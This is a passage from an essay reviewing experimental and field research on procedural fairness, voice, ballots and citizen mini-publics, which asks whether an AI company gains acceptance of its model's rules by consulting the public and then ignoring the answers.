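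Procedural fairness may matter more to people who feel uncertain, even if their uncertainty isn't about a particular authority. In *Uncertainty management*, Van den Bos (2001) prompted some participants to think about being uncertain in general, and procedural fairness then had a stronger effect on their feelings. In *The role of authority power in explaining procedural fairness effects*, Van Dijke, De Cremer and Mayer (2010) argue that unfair procedures damage trust most when the authority has a great deal of power over people, which makes sense if people use procedures to judge how much danger they are in.

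Not knowing whether to trust an authority is different from distrusting it. Bianchi, Brockner, Van den Bos and their colleagues found in three studies that trust affects when a fair process helps most. When trust was high, people reacted especially badly if the process and the result were both unfair, so a fair process helped most when the result was bad. When trust was low, people reacted especially well if both were fair, so a fair process helped most when the result was good. An authority that people distrust may therefore gain least from a fair process among those who lost, the people it most needs to win over.

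How an authority behaves can also affect whether people mind being heard too late. *When Does Voice Have to be More Than Only Listening?* reports two laboratory experiments in which people who spoke after a decision felt worse, and were more willing to withdraw, than people who spoke before it, but only if the leader seemed confident. The researchers had predicted that people would want real influence from such a leader. Another possibility is that people think a hesitant leader might still change the decision, but that a confident one has stopped listening. The experiments compared early voice with late voice, so they don't show that being heard late by a confident leader is worse than not being heard at all.

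### What the accounts imply for an AI company

None of these experiments involved an AI company, so applying their results to one is an inference. Suppose a company pays 1,000 anonymous people in several countries to answer questions about how its model should behave, and then leaves its rules unchanged.

On the control account, the survey would do little for respondents who understood that their answers couldn't change anything. Some would probably expect influence anyway, because each sees one questionnaire and may give little thought to the other 999, just as the contestants gave little thought to their rivals. Any goodwill based on this mistake should fade when the company announces that the rules will stay the same.

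The group-value account gives the company even less reason for optimism. Most respondents don't belong to any group the company represents, and people in other countries may see it as an outsider. Because respondents are anonymous, the company can't show that it respects them as members of a particular community. Payment may also make the survey feel more like a small job than an invitation to take part. The same questions might do more good if they came from a body that respondents already consider their own, such as a national assembly or a trade union.

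The value-expressive account is more encouraging, because people could benefit even if the company ignored their answers. But they would need to have something they wanted to say, and people who join a survey for the money may never have thought about how a chatbot should behave. Users who write in to complain would be more likely to benefit. A longer form might not help, since players who could write a message to the decision-maker were no more generous than those who could only name a number.

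The uncertainty account predicts the largest benefit. AI companies are powerful, and most people know little about how they make decisions, so being asked could be one of the few clues respondents have. The benefit should be smaller among people who care little about the model's rules or have already made up their minds about the company. Among people who distrust the company, the survey would probably most benefit those who already like the rules.

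Much also depends on whether respondents believe anyone considered their answers. On the group-value and uncertainty accounts, they have good reason to care about this, because an unread answer is a poor sign of respect or trustworthiness. It should matter much less if speaking is valuable in itself, as the value-expressive account holds. A company could test this by telling every respondent that the rules are final, then telling a random half that a staff member will read their comments and the other half that nobody will. If both halves rated the process equally fair, and fairer than people who were never asked rated it, the value-expressive account would look much stronger.

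## Does having a say make people accept and obey decisions?

Having a say can change what people do as well as how they feel. The best evidence for this comes from laboratory experiments with binding votes, but the immediate change in behaviour came from people who had voted for the rule, not from those who had voted against it. In field experiments, people who could vote were more satisfied with decisions, which is a change in attitudes rather than behaviour. When a policy is divisive, acceptance depends much more on whether people got what they wanted than on how the decision was made.

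### Do people cooperate more under a rule they chose?

*Institutions and Behavior* (Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman, 2010) cites findings that farmers break irrigation rules less often when they wrote the rules themselves, and that tax evasion is lower in Swiss cantons where citizens participate more in politics. Neither finding shows that participation causes compliance. Farmers who manage to agree on rules may be unusually cooperative, and might have obeyed the same rules if an official had imposed them (a selection effect).

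Dal Bó and his colleagues put 276 students at Brown University into anonymous groups of four, and the students played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma in changing pairs. Each player earned 50 points if both cooperated and 40 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 60 and the cooperator earned 10. A player therefore earned more by defecting, whatever the other player did, even though both earned more if both cooperated than if both defected. By the tenth round, only 7% of students were cooperating.

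Each group then voted on what amounted to a fine of 12 points for defecting against a cooperator. With the fine, that move earns 48 points, so cooperating becomes the better reply to a partner who cooperates. Cooperating is still risky, because a player gains by it only if the partner is more than about 94% likely to cooperate.

After the vote, the computer chose at random whether to count the votes. If it counted them, the majority won and the computer broke any tie. If it ignored them, it decided at random whether to impose the fine. The students learned whether there was a fine and whether their votes had decided the matter, but not how many people had voted each way.

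As a result, some students who had voted for the fine got it because their group chose it, and others got it because the computer imposed it. Both sets had voted the same way and now faced the same payoffs, so any difference in their behavior could not be due to one set having more people inclined to vote for fines. The table shows the share who cooperated in the first round after the vote.

| Student's own vote | Group chose the fine | Computer imposed the fine | Group rejected the fine | Computer imposed no fine |
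|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the fine | 82% | 58% | 24% | 24% |
| Against the fine | 41% | 42% | 15% | 4% |
| All students | 72% | 50% | 18% | 15% |

Among students who had voted for the fine, cooperation was 24 points higher when the group had chosen it, but the group's choice made no difference among those who had voted against it.

The bottom row overstates the average effect of the vote, because 76% of students in groups that chose the fine had voted for it, compared with 52% where the computer imposed it. A later paper, *The Democracy Effect*, corrects for this by weighting each type of voter by its share of all participants. Weighting the table's figures this way gives cooperation of 63% under a chosen fine and 50% under an imposed one, so the vote adds about 13 points rather than 22. Dal Bó and his colleagues get a similar figure by splitting the 55-point gap between groups that chose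 the fine and groups that rejected it. They attribute 4 points to selection, 36 to the fine itself and 14 to the group having chosen it.

The effect is less certain than these figures suggest. Among groups that had split two against two, cooperation over the next ten rounds averaged 52% when the vote brought in the fine and 44% when the computer did. With only 11 such groups, that gap could be due to chance. Among students who had voted for the fine, the effect came almost entirely from those with lower scores in the mathematics part of a university entrance test. Of these students, 86% cooperated when the vote brought in the fine and 38% when the computer did. Among higher scorers, the figures were 77% and 76%.

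### Why would a vote change behaviour?

Voting might increase cooperation only because people learn about each other from the result. A student whose group has chosen the fine knows that others probably voted for it and may expect them to cooperate. Dal Bó and his colleagues tested this by telling 148 students in new sessions whether at least two or at most two members of their group had voted for the fine. When the computer imposed the fine, students who had voted for it and knew that at least two members had done so cooperated 62.5% of the time, well short of the 82% when the group chose it by vote. On these figures, information explains about a fifth of the original gap.

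Voting may also work by helping people coordinate. When cooperating is worthwhile only for someone who is almost certain that others will cooperate too, a joint decision may give everyone a reason to expect that they will. *The Democracy Effect* gives this explanation some support. The paper confirms the effect in the 2010 data but finds none in a new experiment where people worked at a task and their pay did not depend on anyone else's effort. If people felt obliged to follow rules they had helped choose, we would expect a vote to matter in both experiments.

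This is discouraging for an AI company, because its situation looks more like the second experiment than the first. A user who rewords a request to get round a refusal gains just as much whether or not other users do the same. The students who had voted against the fine are the closest match for the users a company most needs to persuade. They cooperated more over the following rounds if their group had chosen the fine, but partly because they kept meeting partners who had voted for it and were cooperating. The difference was no longer detectable after the sixth round. Only 17 students were in this position, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect on them.

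The experiment is also evidence about decision control more than about voice, because every student voted and the comparison is between votes that counted and votes that the computer ignored. Without a group that never voted, we can't be sure whether counting the votes made students cooperate more or ignoring them made students cooperate less. Students who voted for the fine and didn't get it cooperated equally rarely whether other students had outvoted them or the computer had overruled them. That is some evidence against the second explanation, although their cooperation was already so low that it had little room to fall.

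### Do people want influence or the results it brings?

Political scientists distinguish input legitimacy, which comes from people's part in choosing who governs and how, from output legitimacy, which comes from solving problems well. Engel (2026), in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, describes a 2024 laboratory experiment in which he and his colleagues compared the two. Participants earned money at a tedious task and were supposed to pay 30% of it in tax. By default, the tax went to one organisation chosen at random from a list of ten, but participants could give up some of their earnings to have a say in where it went. Under one rule the most popular organisation received all the money, under another the top three shared it, and under a third each organisation's share grew with its votes.

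The more influence participants had, the more they were willing to pay for it and the more honestly they paid their tax, with real money at stake. But most participants correctly believed that other people would pick organisations that they also found acceptable. Engel and his colleagues concluded that participants wanted influence mainly to send the money where they wanted it to go.

If that is right, participants' honesty may depend on expecting to win the vote. Someone who expects other voters to choose a cause they dislike has less reason to buy a vote, and perhaps less reason to pay the tax. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether people accept the result when they lose, because most participants did not expect to lose.

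### Village votes in Indonesia

Laboratory groups are small and last an hour, but *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods* (Olken, 2010) tested the effect of a vote in 49 Indonesian villages that were applying for projects such as roads, wells and irrigation under a national programme. Each village put forward two proposals, a general one and one that only women chose. In 32 villages, representatives picked the proposals at meetings attended by about 48 people, out of an average village population of 2,200. In the other 17, every adult could vote, and about 800 did. Olken assigned villages to the two methods at random, and all of them drew up their lists of possible projects in the same way.

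The ballots hardly changed the kind of general project that villages chose. Roads and bridges made up 59% of the choices in ballot villages and 61% in meeting villages. This is close to a binding vote with a predictable result.

Villagers were nevertheless much happier where ballots were used. The share who said the project matched their wishes, at least somewhat, was 21 percentage points higher than in the meeting villages, and the share satisfied with the programme as a whole was 13 points higher. They also rated the choice as fairer. Their opinions of the village head and the president did not change, so the higher ratings did not simply reflect a better view of government in general.

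Villagers in ballot villages were also 17 percentage points more likely to say they would contribute to the project, mostly with their own labour. This stated intention is the closest the trial came to measuring behaviour. Olken did not follow the villages into the construction phase, and fewer than a quarter of the proposals received funding.

However, the ballots also changed the projects somewhat. They moved the general projects towards smaller and more central hamlets and the women's projects towards poorer ones, and the types of project women chose came closer to what village leaders wanted. Villagers might therefore have been happier because the ballots produced better projects. Olken checked this by controlling for each project's type and location and for how well it matched each respondent's preferences. The ballot's effect on whether people thought the project matched their wishes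 fell only from 5.9 to 4.5 points on a 100-point scale, but its effect on willingness to contribute fell from 17 points to 10. Most of the change in how people saw the projects therefore seems to come from the voting itself, but about two-fifths of the change in willingness to contribute may come from differences in the projects.

The results for men and women also suggest that the process itself raised satisfaction. Both men and women could vote on the general project, and both became more satisfied with it. Satisfaction with the women's project rose only among women, who were the only people allowed to vote on it.

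But the ballots also changed village politics. Villagers were 34 percentage points more likely to report that somebody had tried to win their support. In one village, the head persuaded people in one hamlet to vote for another hamlet's project by promising to push for a road for them later. Olken found no systematic evidence of such deals, but could not rule them out. People may also have enjoyed having others seek their votes, which would not happen with a company's online survey.

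The gains were largest in poor villages. A ballot raised perceived fairness by about 12 points on the same scale in a village poorer than 90% of the sample, but had essentially no effect in a village richer than 90%. These results all come from the weeks or months after the vote, and Olken warns that satisfaction might fade if people notice that ballots keep producing the same projects.

### A ballot against a consultation in Afghanistan

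*Direct Democracy and Resource Allocation* (Beath, Christia and Enikolopov, 2013) reports a larger trial, which compared options more like those an AI company faces. It randomly assigned 250 Afghan villages to select development projects either by secret ballot or through a consultation meeting. Anyone could attend the meeting and speak, but an elected council made the decision afterwards at its own discretion, so villagers had voice without decision control.

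Few villagers used their chance to have a say. About 143 attended a typical meeting, roughly a third of the adults. About half of the council members present gave an opinion, compared with one in eight of the village men and one in twenty of the women. Observers judged that the council alone made the final choice in 35% of the meetings.

In Afghanistan, unlike in Indonesia, the ballots affected which projects won. Leading men's preferences influenced the choice at meetings but not in ballots, and projects chosen by ballot were farther from the village headman's house. Beath and his colleagues suggest that their larger sample made such changes easier to detect. Indonesian villages also received money for general projects regularly, so their leaders could trade support from one year to the next, while Afghan villagers had no guarantee of another grant.

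After work on most projects had begun, the researchers surveyed about 4,500 people. They measured satisfaction with an index of four answers, including whether respondents were satisfied with the village leaders and whether they disagreed with a recent decision. The index was 0.084 standard deviations higher in ballot villages, a small difference. Controlling for the type of project and for whose preferences it matched reduced the difference only to 0.073. Here too, most of the gain appears to come from the vote itself, although the researchers call this evidence suggestive because they could not assign the projects at random.

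In the journal version of *Direct democracy and resource allocation*, Beath, Christia and Enikolopov (2017) report no systematic evidence that projects chosen by ballot had a greater impact on average. People in ballot villages still had a better opinion of the local economy. This makes it less likely that they were only responding to better results, but it also shows that satisfaction can rise without any measurable improvement in people's lives.

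Both trials compare a vote with a weaker form of participation. Neither included villages where officials chose a project without asking anybody, so they can't show how consultation compares with having no say at all. Most adults in the ballot villages also took part in person, whereas a developer's survey reaches a tiny fraction of a model's users.

### When the outcome matters more than the procedure

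In the Indonesian villages, holding a ballot raised people's sense that the project matched their wishes by 5.9 points, roughly as much as choosing the type of project they liked best, which raised it by 5.5. Building the project in their own hamlet raised it by 9.6 points.

In Swedish experiments, by contrast, whether people accepted a decision depended mainly on whether it was the one they had wanted. *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues, 2019) reports 27 experiments, mostly with high-school students. In 18 of them, participants read about a decision, such as a ban on religious symbols in schools, and how their municipality had made it, for instance by a vote of politicians, by experts or by referendum. In the other nine, the researchers gave school classes real money, about $290 on average, to donate to Doctors Without Borders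 or spend on a party, and randomly varied how each class made the decision.

This is compatible with people caring about fairness. A procedure affects acceptance by making people think the process was fairer, which then makes them more willing to accept the result. The total effect is the product of these two effects. Suppose a better procedure raises perceived fairness by 0.3 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of perceived fairness raises acceptance by 0.4 standard deviations. The procedure then raises acceptance by only 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 standard deviations, even though a researcher who studied either step alone would find a respectable effect.

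Outcomes affect acceptance more directly than voice does. People accept a decision because they like it, and liking it also tends to make them judge the process more kindly. A student who wanted the party and didn't get it may decide that the class discussion was one-sided. Voice has to work in two steps, first by making the process seem fairer and then by making people more willing to accept the decision. Esaiasson and his colleagues argue that much earlier research examined only one of these steps, or treated the large effect of outcomes as a technical check of little interest. Most experiments on voice measured perceived fairness, and even a reliable effect on that may produce little acceptance.

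The stakes probably explain part of the difference between Sweden and the villages. Villagers who lost the vote might still get a new road for their village, while students who opposed the ban on religious symbols got a rule they thought was wrong. Esaiasson and his colleagues cite work by Skitka and others arguing that fair procedure matters little to people with strong moral convictions about the outcome. They also cite survey experiments in Switzerland and the United States in which procedures didn't affect people's reactions when the issue was important to them.

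Many disputes about AI values are of this kind. Someone who believes that a chatbot should never help a person obtain an abortion, or always should, is unlikely to accept the opposite rule because a company ran a survey. Having a say could do more to make people accept rules about which they have mild preferences, such as how much a model hedges its answers. But such rules are usually defaults, for which it matters least whether the losing side accepts the result.

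Some of this research is more favourable to consultation. Esaiasson and two co-authors used a survey experiment and a case study of a real decision to examine how politicians can win acceptance. Listening to citizens and explaining the decision worked better than following majority opinion, as long as citizens were convinced that the politicians had paid attention to their views. This might reassure a company that intends to keep control of its rules. However, people who disliked the decision found it hard to believe that anyone had listened, so consultation may do least to win over the people most likely to reject a decision.

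### Do people obey the law because authorities treat them fairly?

The boldest claim about behaviour comes from research on policing. For his 1990 book *Why People Obey the Law*, the psychologist Tom Tyler surveyed 1,575 Chicago residents and interviewed about half of them again a year later. People who saw the police and courts as legitimate reported breaking fewer everyday laws, such as those against speeding and littering. People who felt that officials had treated them fairly were more likely to see the authorities as legitimate. Engel cites Tyler's work for the view that how people feel officials have treated them, or someone close to them, is the most important source of compliance with almost any legal rule.

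Tyler relied on people's reports of their own behaviour, and it is uncertain whether fair treatment caused that behaviour. In a 2017 review, the criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep objected that nobody had shown that fair treatment causes people to obey the law. Someone brought up to respect authority may both obey the law and think well of the police. Someone who often breaks the law will have more unpleasant encounters with officers, so breaking the law could lead to a low opinion of the police. Following the same people for a year helps with the second problem but not much with the first.

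Randomised trials avoid both problems, because chance determines who gets the fairer treatment. Lorraine Mazerolle and her colleagues ran one at 60 roadside breath-testing operations in Queensland, Australia. At half of them, officers followed a script that had them tell drivers the stops were random, ask for their views, explain that the test was for safety and thank them. Those drivers thought better of the police. But the researchers relied on a questionnaire that most drivers never returned, and they did not observe whether anyone was less likely to drink and drive afterwards.

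David Weisburd and his colleagues came closer to measuring behaviour in a 2022 trial at 120 high-crime locations in three American cities. Officers with intensive training in fair procedure patrolled some of the locations, and officers without it patrolled the rest. Recorded crime fell by 14% where the trained officers patrolled, relative to the other locations, and the trained officers made far fewer arrests. Residents there were less likely to think that the police harassed people or used unnecessary force, but they did not rate the police as significantly fairer or more legitimate. Tyler's theory is that fair treatment reduces crime by making the police seem legitimate. Since perceived legitimacy did not detectably rise in this trial, something else about how the trained officers worked may have reduced crime.

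Even a clear effect on compliance would be weak evidence about voice, because these trials combined voice with respect, neutrality and explanation. A driver who responded well to the Queensland script may have cared about the explanation and the thanks, and hardly noticed the invitation to comment. An AI company could provide the other three without consulting anyone. A model refusing a request is in roughly the officer's position, and it can give a reason and avoid treating the user as a suspect. No police trial has tested whether users would be less likely to look for a way around the refusal if the company had also asked their opinion of the rule.

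## Does consulting a few people persuade the many who were not asked?

AI companies will never ask most of their users for an opinion. OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec had about 1,000 participants, while a popular chatbot has hundreds of millions of users. With 500 million users, that is one participant for every 500,000. Even if taking part had made all 1,000 enthusiastic supporters of OpenAI's rules, users' average opinion would not have measurably changed.

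A consultation can therefore win broad acceptance only by persuading onlookers, people who took no part but know that others did. Its overall effect is roughly the share of users who hear about it multiplied by its effect on those who do. In experiments, people who hear about a consultation tend to rate the resulting decision as fairer, even when they dislike it, and become slightly more willing to accept it. The bigger obstacle is that hardly anyone hears about real consultations.

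Good evidence about onlookers is fairly recent. In *Small-Scale Deliberation and Mass Democracy*, van der Does and Jacquet reviewed 60 studies from 1999 to 2018 on the wider effects of mini-publics and judged the evidence for most of these effects tentative.

### Reading about a constitution that others helped to write

Governments drafting a national constitution face much the same problem as an AI company, because only some citizens will comment and everybody has to live with the result. They now routinely invite comments, although Hudson had found earlier that these rarely change the text much. In *A Fair Process Matters* (2024), Hirschl and Hudson tried to explain how such comments could still make people support a constitution. They ran two online experiments across six countries in 2021. Participants imagined that their country was drafting a constitution, read a draft, and returned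 later to read a revised version and say how much they supported it.

In one experiment, 1,150 people from Australia, Ireland, Switzerland and the United Kingdom completed two stages. They read only five articles of a constitution, on subjects such as free expression and the right to life. Some of them voted on how each article should change, for example whether it should permit or prohibit abortion. The researchers then showed these voters revisions that followed all of their votes, went against all of them, or were random. Support for the constitution in each of these groups did not differ significantly, at the 5% level, from support in a control group that had not voted.

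This may be weak evidence that taking part makes no difference, because getting the result they had voted for made no difference to these people either. Outcomes usually matter a great deal, so many participants may have forgotten their votes or not taken a fictional constitution seriously. If so, the experiment could easily have missed an effect of taking part.

In the other experiment, 1,299 people from Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States finished both stages. They read a full constitution, adapted from a draft that Iceland crowdsourced in 2011. One group wrote comments on it. Another group wrote nothing but later read that tens of thousands of people had commented in a public consultation, that staff had analysed the comments, and that the elected assembly had considered them carefully. Some people did both. Everyone then read the same revised text, which took no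 account of the participants' comments.

Onlookers who read the account supported the constitution more than the control group did, by 0.25 points on an index (standard deviation about 0.9) and 0.56 points on a scale from 1 to 10. Writing comments had no detectable effect. Hirschl and Hudson conclude that the appearance of a fair process is the link between participation and support, whether or not the public's input changes the text.

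If they are right, a company might gain more from publicising a consultation than from inviting more people to it. But the evidence is weak. The same account made no detectable difference in the five-article experiment or among people in the full-text experiment who had also written comments. The positive result comes from only 467 people, because the researchers left out anyone who spent less than ten minutes on the second survey. People who had to read the account probably took longer, so this cut-off may have kept different kinds of people in different groups.

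Hirschl and Hudson analysed all the participants country by country and found that the account had no significant effect at the 5% level in any of the four countries. The average of the four estimates, weighted by precision, was a rise of about 0.07 points, which could easily be due to chance. Commenting may even have reduced some people's support. Americans who wrote comments supported the constitution 0.25 points less than those in the control group, although the result for Canadians was in the opposite direction.

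Readers may also have believed that the public influenced the text, because they read that the assembly used the comments to inform its deliberations. So even a more reliable result would not show that onlookers value a consultation they know has no effect.

A constitution can also win acceptance without consultation. Hirschl and Hudson point out that Japan's 1946 constitution and Germany's 1949 constitution now have wide support, although the public took no part in writing them and foreign drafters were heavily involved in both.

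### Forty residents decide

Experiments on mini-publics give stronger evidence, partly because participants judge one decision at a time. Werner and Marien (2020), in *Process vs. Outcome?*, analysed twelve experiments from the Netherlands and Sweden with 5,352 participants in total. In all twelve, people rated a decision as fairer when citizens had taken part in making it than when representatives had made it alone.

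Only the three Dutch experiments, with about 2,500 people, tested a mini-public. The Swedish data came from the experiments by Esaiasson and his colleagues. People in those experiments voted or could imagine voting, so the results are weak evidence of how onlookers react.

The Dutch participants watched a short cartoon about a decision in their municipality and said which option they preferred. Some then learned that an independent organisation had invited 40 randomly chosen residents to discuss the question, and that the council had done what most of those residents wanted. The others learned that the council had decided alone. The table shows the results from *Process vs. Outcome?* on a fairness scale from 0 to 1.

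| Decision | Effect of the forum on people who lost | Effect of the forum on people who won | Effect of winning when the council decided alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether to open a centre for asylum seekers | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Whether to hire more police or more social workers | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Whether to cut police or social workers | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

People who disliked the outcome responded to the forum at least about as strongly as people who liked it. But the forum mattered far more when the municipality had something extra to offer than when it was cutting the same two services. The researchers worded the fairness question differently in the hiring experiment, which may explain some of this gap. Otherwise, the gap fits the pattern in the Swedish research, where procedures did little to help people accept a decision they strongly opposed. A company might therefore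 find that consultation helps more with a new feature than with a new restriction.

The Dutch forum also had more power than AI companies usually give the public. Study participants learned that the municipality would carry out whichever plan most of the 40 residents supported, which effectively gave a small group decision control. The results therefore concern how onlookers respond to a decision that other citizens effectively made.

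### When everyone loses

Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022), in *Scaling Up?*, focused on people who disliked the outcome and measured both whether they would accept it and whether they thought it fair. They asked 1,309 Irish citizens whether the country should introduce a basic income of €200 a week for every adult. Each respondent then read that the decision had gone against their preference. The researchers varied whether a mini-public had first made a recommendation, and whether parliament or a referendum had made the final decision.

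A mini-public raised perceived fairness by 0.70 points on a scale from 0 to 10 (27% of a standard deviation) and acceptance of the decision by 0.36 points (14%). As in the Swedish experiments, acceptance rose by much less than perceived fairness. Both gains were larger when the final decision followed the mini-public's advice (0.96 and 0.58 points) than when it did not.

The decision went against every respondent, so the mini-public had always disagreed with the respondent when its advice was followed and agreed when it was not. The larger gains may therefore come partly from learning that a group of ordinary people had studied the question and reached the opposite conclusion. The mini-public does not seem to have persuaded respondents about basic income itself, since they were equally likely to change their minds in every version of the story. They may have found it easier to accept losing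 to other citizens than to politicians.

The gains were about the same for people with strong and weak opinions on basic income, which is more encouraging than the evidence on strong moral convictions. But a strong opinion on a welfare scheme isn't necessarily a moral conviction like those many people hold on abortion, where they regard the opposite view as immoral.

Kim, Nam and colleagues (2026) extended this research to South Korea in *Participatory process, anti-elitism, and legitimacy beliefs in local policy-making*, a survey of 2,083 adults. Respondents read about two local decisions, one to spend more on a public park and one to merge schools that were losing pupils. Some read that the local authority had consulted a citizens' forum, and others read that it had decided without the public. For both decisions, consultation raised the average rating of how legitimate, fair and appropriate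 the process was, and the difference was significant at the 1% level.

Supporters and opponents of each policy both gave higher ratings when there had been a forum. The forum tended to make more difference to opponents of the school merger than to its supporters, but more difference to supporters of the park than to its opponents. Kim and colleagues suggest that people who lose a school care more about whether the process was fair, but they proposed this explanation only after seeing the results. The decisions were also hypothetical and concerned other places. A person might approve of how another town closed a school and still oppose a closure in their own town.

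All three sets of experiments probably overstate how much a consultation would improve on saying nothing, because their comparison groups were told that the public had not been consulted. The Dutch group heard that some people had proposed a forum and that the municipality had decided not to hold one. The Irish respondents all read about a possible mini-public before some of them learned that there hadn't been one, and the Korean group read that the public had taken no part. As with the contests run by Hildreth and colleagues, an AI company would learn more from a comparison with people who had never heard of a consultation.

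### What are onlookers responding to?

Consulting a few people may persuade onlookers who see people like themselves in the group. Germann and colleagues cite evidence that citizens think the members of mini-publics resemble them more than elected politicians do. They also cite research from Belgium and Northern Ireland that found mixed support for choosing decision-makers by lot, so this resemblance doesn't persuade everyone.

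An AI company would find it harder to offer this reassurance. A resident of a Dutch town can easily imagine 40 of her neighbours in the town hall, and knows that the organisers could have picked her. A nurse in Brazil may feel she has little in common with 1,000 strangers who filled in a form, especially if most of them live in other countries or signed up through a survey firm. The company could publish the participants' ages, occupations and nationalities, but doing so might weaken its case if some groups were missing.

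Onlookers also seem to respond to who loses power. In Ireland, the gains came from people who rated their trust in politicians at 5 out of 10 or lower. Mini-publics made no detectable difference to people with more trust, even when the final decision followed the advice. In South Korea, the benefit was greater among people who thought badly of political elites. For the school merger, Kim and colleagues found this pattern with three of their four survey statements about elites. Each extra point of agreement with any of the three, on a five-point scale, added 0.115 to 0.187 points to the effect of consultation.

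This seems to conflict with the studies by Bianchi and colleagues, in which, among people who had lost, a fair process helped distrusted authorities least. The most likely explanation is that a mini-public, besides making a distrusted politician behave better, brings in other citizens, whom a distrustful person may prefer to the politician. A company that chooses the participants, writes the questions and keeps the final decision gives other citizens a much smaller role. It would probably be more persuasive to distrustful users if an independent body ran the consultation and the company committed in advance to following the result.

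A referendum gives onlookers a vote, and in Ireland it raised perceived fairness by 1.47 points and acceptance by 1.15, roughly two and three times the average gains from a mini-public, respectively. But Kim and colleagues point out that their results are compatible with people wanting ordinary citizens to have a say while preferring not to give up their own time. If that preference is common, a small consultation could satisfy many users who would never answer a survey, provided they knew about it.

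### What if hardly anyone hears about it?

Researchers who use hypothetical scenarios tell every respondent what happened. Outside an experiment, people have to find out for themselves, and few do. The Scottish Government's *Citizens' Assembly of Scotland* covers the country's first national citizens' assembly, which finished in early 2021. By March of that year, 78% of Scots said they had not engaged with it in any way, even by reading an article or hearing about it on the radio. Half did not know what it was for. About 4% felt they knew a lot about it, compared with 25% for the Scottish Parliament.

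Even these figures may be too high, because 2% of respondents said they had volunteered for a later assembly on climate change, which was impossible. Bad publicity was not the problem, since only 12% of the 206 news items the researchers found about the assembly were negative and 51% were positive. But the Sun, Mail, Mirror and Express, which together reached almost 11 million readers a month, published just 14 of those items.

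Elstub, Carrick and colleagues, in *Climate assemblies and the public*, surveyed public opinion on Climate Assembly UK and Scotland's Climate Assembly. Both attracted media coverage, but public awareness of them was low. Many people, including some who were not concerned about climate change, supported the idea of such assemblies when a survey described it to them. A company could likewise find broad approval for public input in an opinion poll and still gain almost nothing from a consultation that few people had heard of.

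The Irish results allow a rough estimate of how much a consultation's average effect shrinks when few people hear about it. Suppose a consultation raises acceptance by 0.58 points on a scale from 0 to 10, the larger of the Irish figures, among people who hear about it, and has no effect on anyone else. If 22% of the public hear about it, as in Scotland, average acceptance rises by 0.58 × 0.22 = 0.13 points. If 1% of a chatbot's users hear about it, the rise is 0.006 points. Even these small rises assume that someone who notices a headline reacts as strongly as someone who has just read how the organisers chose the members and what the members discussed.

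A company may care most about persuading the legislators and journalists who could threaten its freedom to set its own rules. They are more likely than most people to hear about a consultation, but they may also be quicker to question why it took place. The Scottish Government had announced its assembly alongside a bill on referendums, and one opposition politician's first thought was that the assembly would be "a Government stitch up". Legislators who already suspect an AI company of trying to avoid regulation could react the same way.

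Unlike a government, an AI company can show a notice to every user. It could mention the consultation when the model refuses a request, which is when people have a reason to care about it. But people forget such details quickly. In the Irish experiment, just after reading the story, 22% of respondents could not correctly say whether it had involved a mini-public, even though the researchers had already removed people who failed an attention check. A user trying to finish a task would probably take in less. Those who did read the notice would also learn that the company had asked other people about the rules but not them.

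## When does consulting people and ignoring them backfire?

Most users will never learn the outcome of a consultation about a chatbot's rules, but some participants will check. A few will find that the company did the opposite of what they asked for. The consultation has backfired if these people now think worse of the company, or cooperate with it less, than they would have if it had never consulted them.

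Studies that compare people who were consulted and then ignored with people who had no say suggest that asking can backfire, most plausibly when the decision-maker stands to gain from ignoring the answer, but they leave the size of the harm uncertain. Many other studies find that people are less satisfied when a decision-maker rejects their advice than when it is taken. But people whose advice is taken also get what they wanted, so this difference doesn't show that asking did any harm.

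### Folger's frustration effect

Robert Folger reported early cases of this backfiring in the 1977 paper that brought the word "voice" into this research. Participants worked for a manager who decided their pay over several rounds. Some could tell the manager what they thought was fair, and others had to stay silent. Pay improved for some participants and stayed unfairly low for others. Having a voice helped when pay improved, but when pay stayed low, people with a voice could feel worse than those who had to stay silent.

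A worker who has objected to low pay in every round can't blame it on the manager not knowing how he feels, as he could if he had said nothing. Each new refusal also gives him more reason to think that objecting is pointless.

In 1979 Folger and three colleagues found that having a voice could make participants more satisfied with a poor result, which is known as the fair process effect. But when participants learned that their peers thought the result unfair, having a voice could leave them less satisfied than having none. Perhaps people who have had a hearing give the decision-maker the benefit of the doubt until someone else questions the decision. If so, public consultations may work less well than laboratory experiments suggest, because participants in a laboratory usually judge the result alone, while people who disagree with an AI company's rules can find thousands of others online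 who disagree too.

E. Allan Lind and Tom Tyler replied in their 1988 book, *The Social Psychology of Procedural Justice*, that consulting people and then ignoring them rarely backfires. In their view, having a voice normally helps even when the result is bad, and it does harm only when people have strong reason to think the procedure is corrupt, for example because the decision-maker is blatantly biased.

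Lind and Tyler's reply is difficult to test with Folger's own experiments, because a run of bad results is itself evidence of bias. A manager who turns down every request looks unfair even if nothing else about the procedure is suspicious. But if they are right, then in the simpler case of a single refusal by a decision-maker who shows no blatant bias, people should not end up worse off than if they had never spoken.

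### Asking workers what they want and overruling them

*Don't Ask Me If You Will Not Listen* (Corgnet and Hernán-González, 2011) tested something close to this with 186 students paired as managers and workers. Each worker had 12 points, worth $1.50 each, and could give some to the manager, who received two points for every point given. One of five schedules set how much a gift cost the worker. The workers' favourite made small gifts cheap, and the managers' favourite made medium-sized ones cheap.

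Both players first chose the schedule they preferred. The manager could then pay a fee, either 30 cents or $1.50 depending on the session, to see the worker's choice. A manager who had paid could adopt that choice or overrule it. Finally, the worker learned which schedule applied and decided how much to give.

| | Consulted and followed | Never consulted | Consulted and overruled |
|---|---|---|---|
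| Number of pairs | 21 | 49 | 23 |
| Average gift, before doubling | $4.57 | $3.37 | $2.48 |
| Workers who gave nothing | 0% | 31% | 48% |
| Manager's average earnings | $11.61 | $9.73 | $7.24 |

Overruled workers gave 89 cents less than workers whom nobody had consulted. This is the comparison that matters for backfire, and the difference is only marginally significant (p = .09). The difference in the share of workers who gave nothing could easily be due to chance (p = .16). The $2.49 gap in managers' earnings is statistically much clearer, but about 70 cents of it is the fee for consulting workers.

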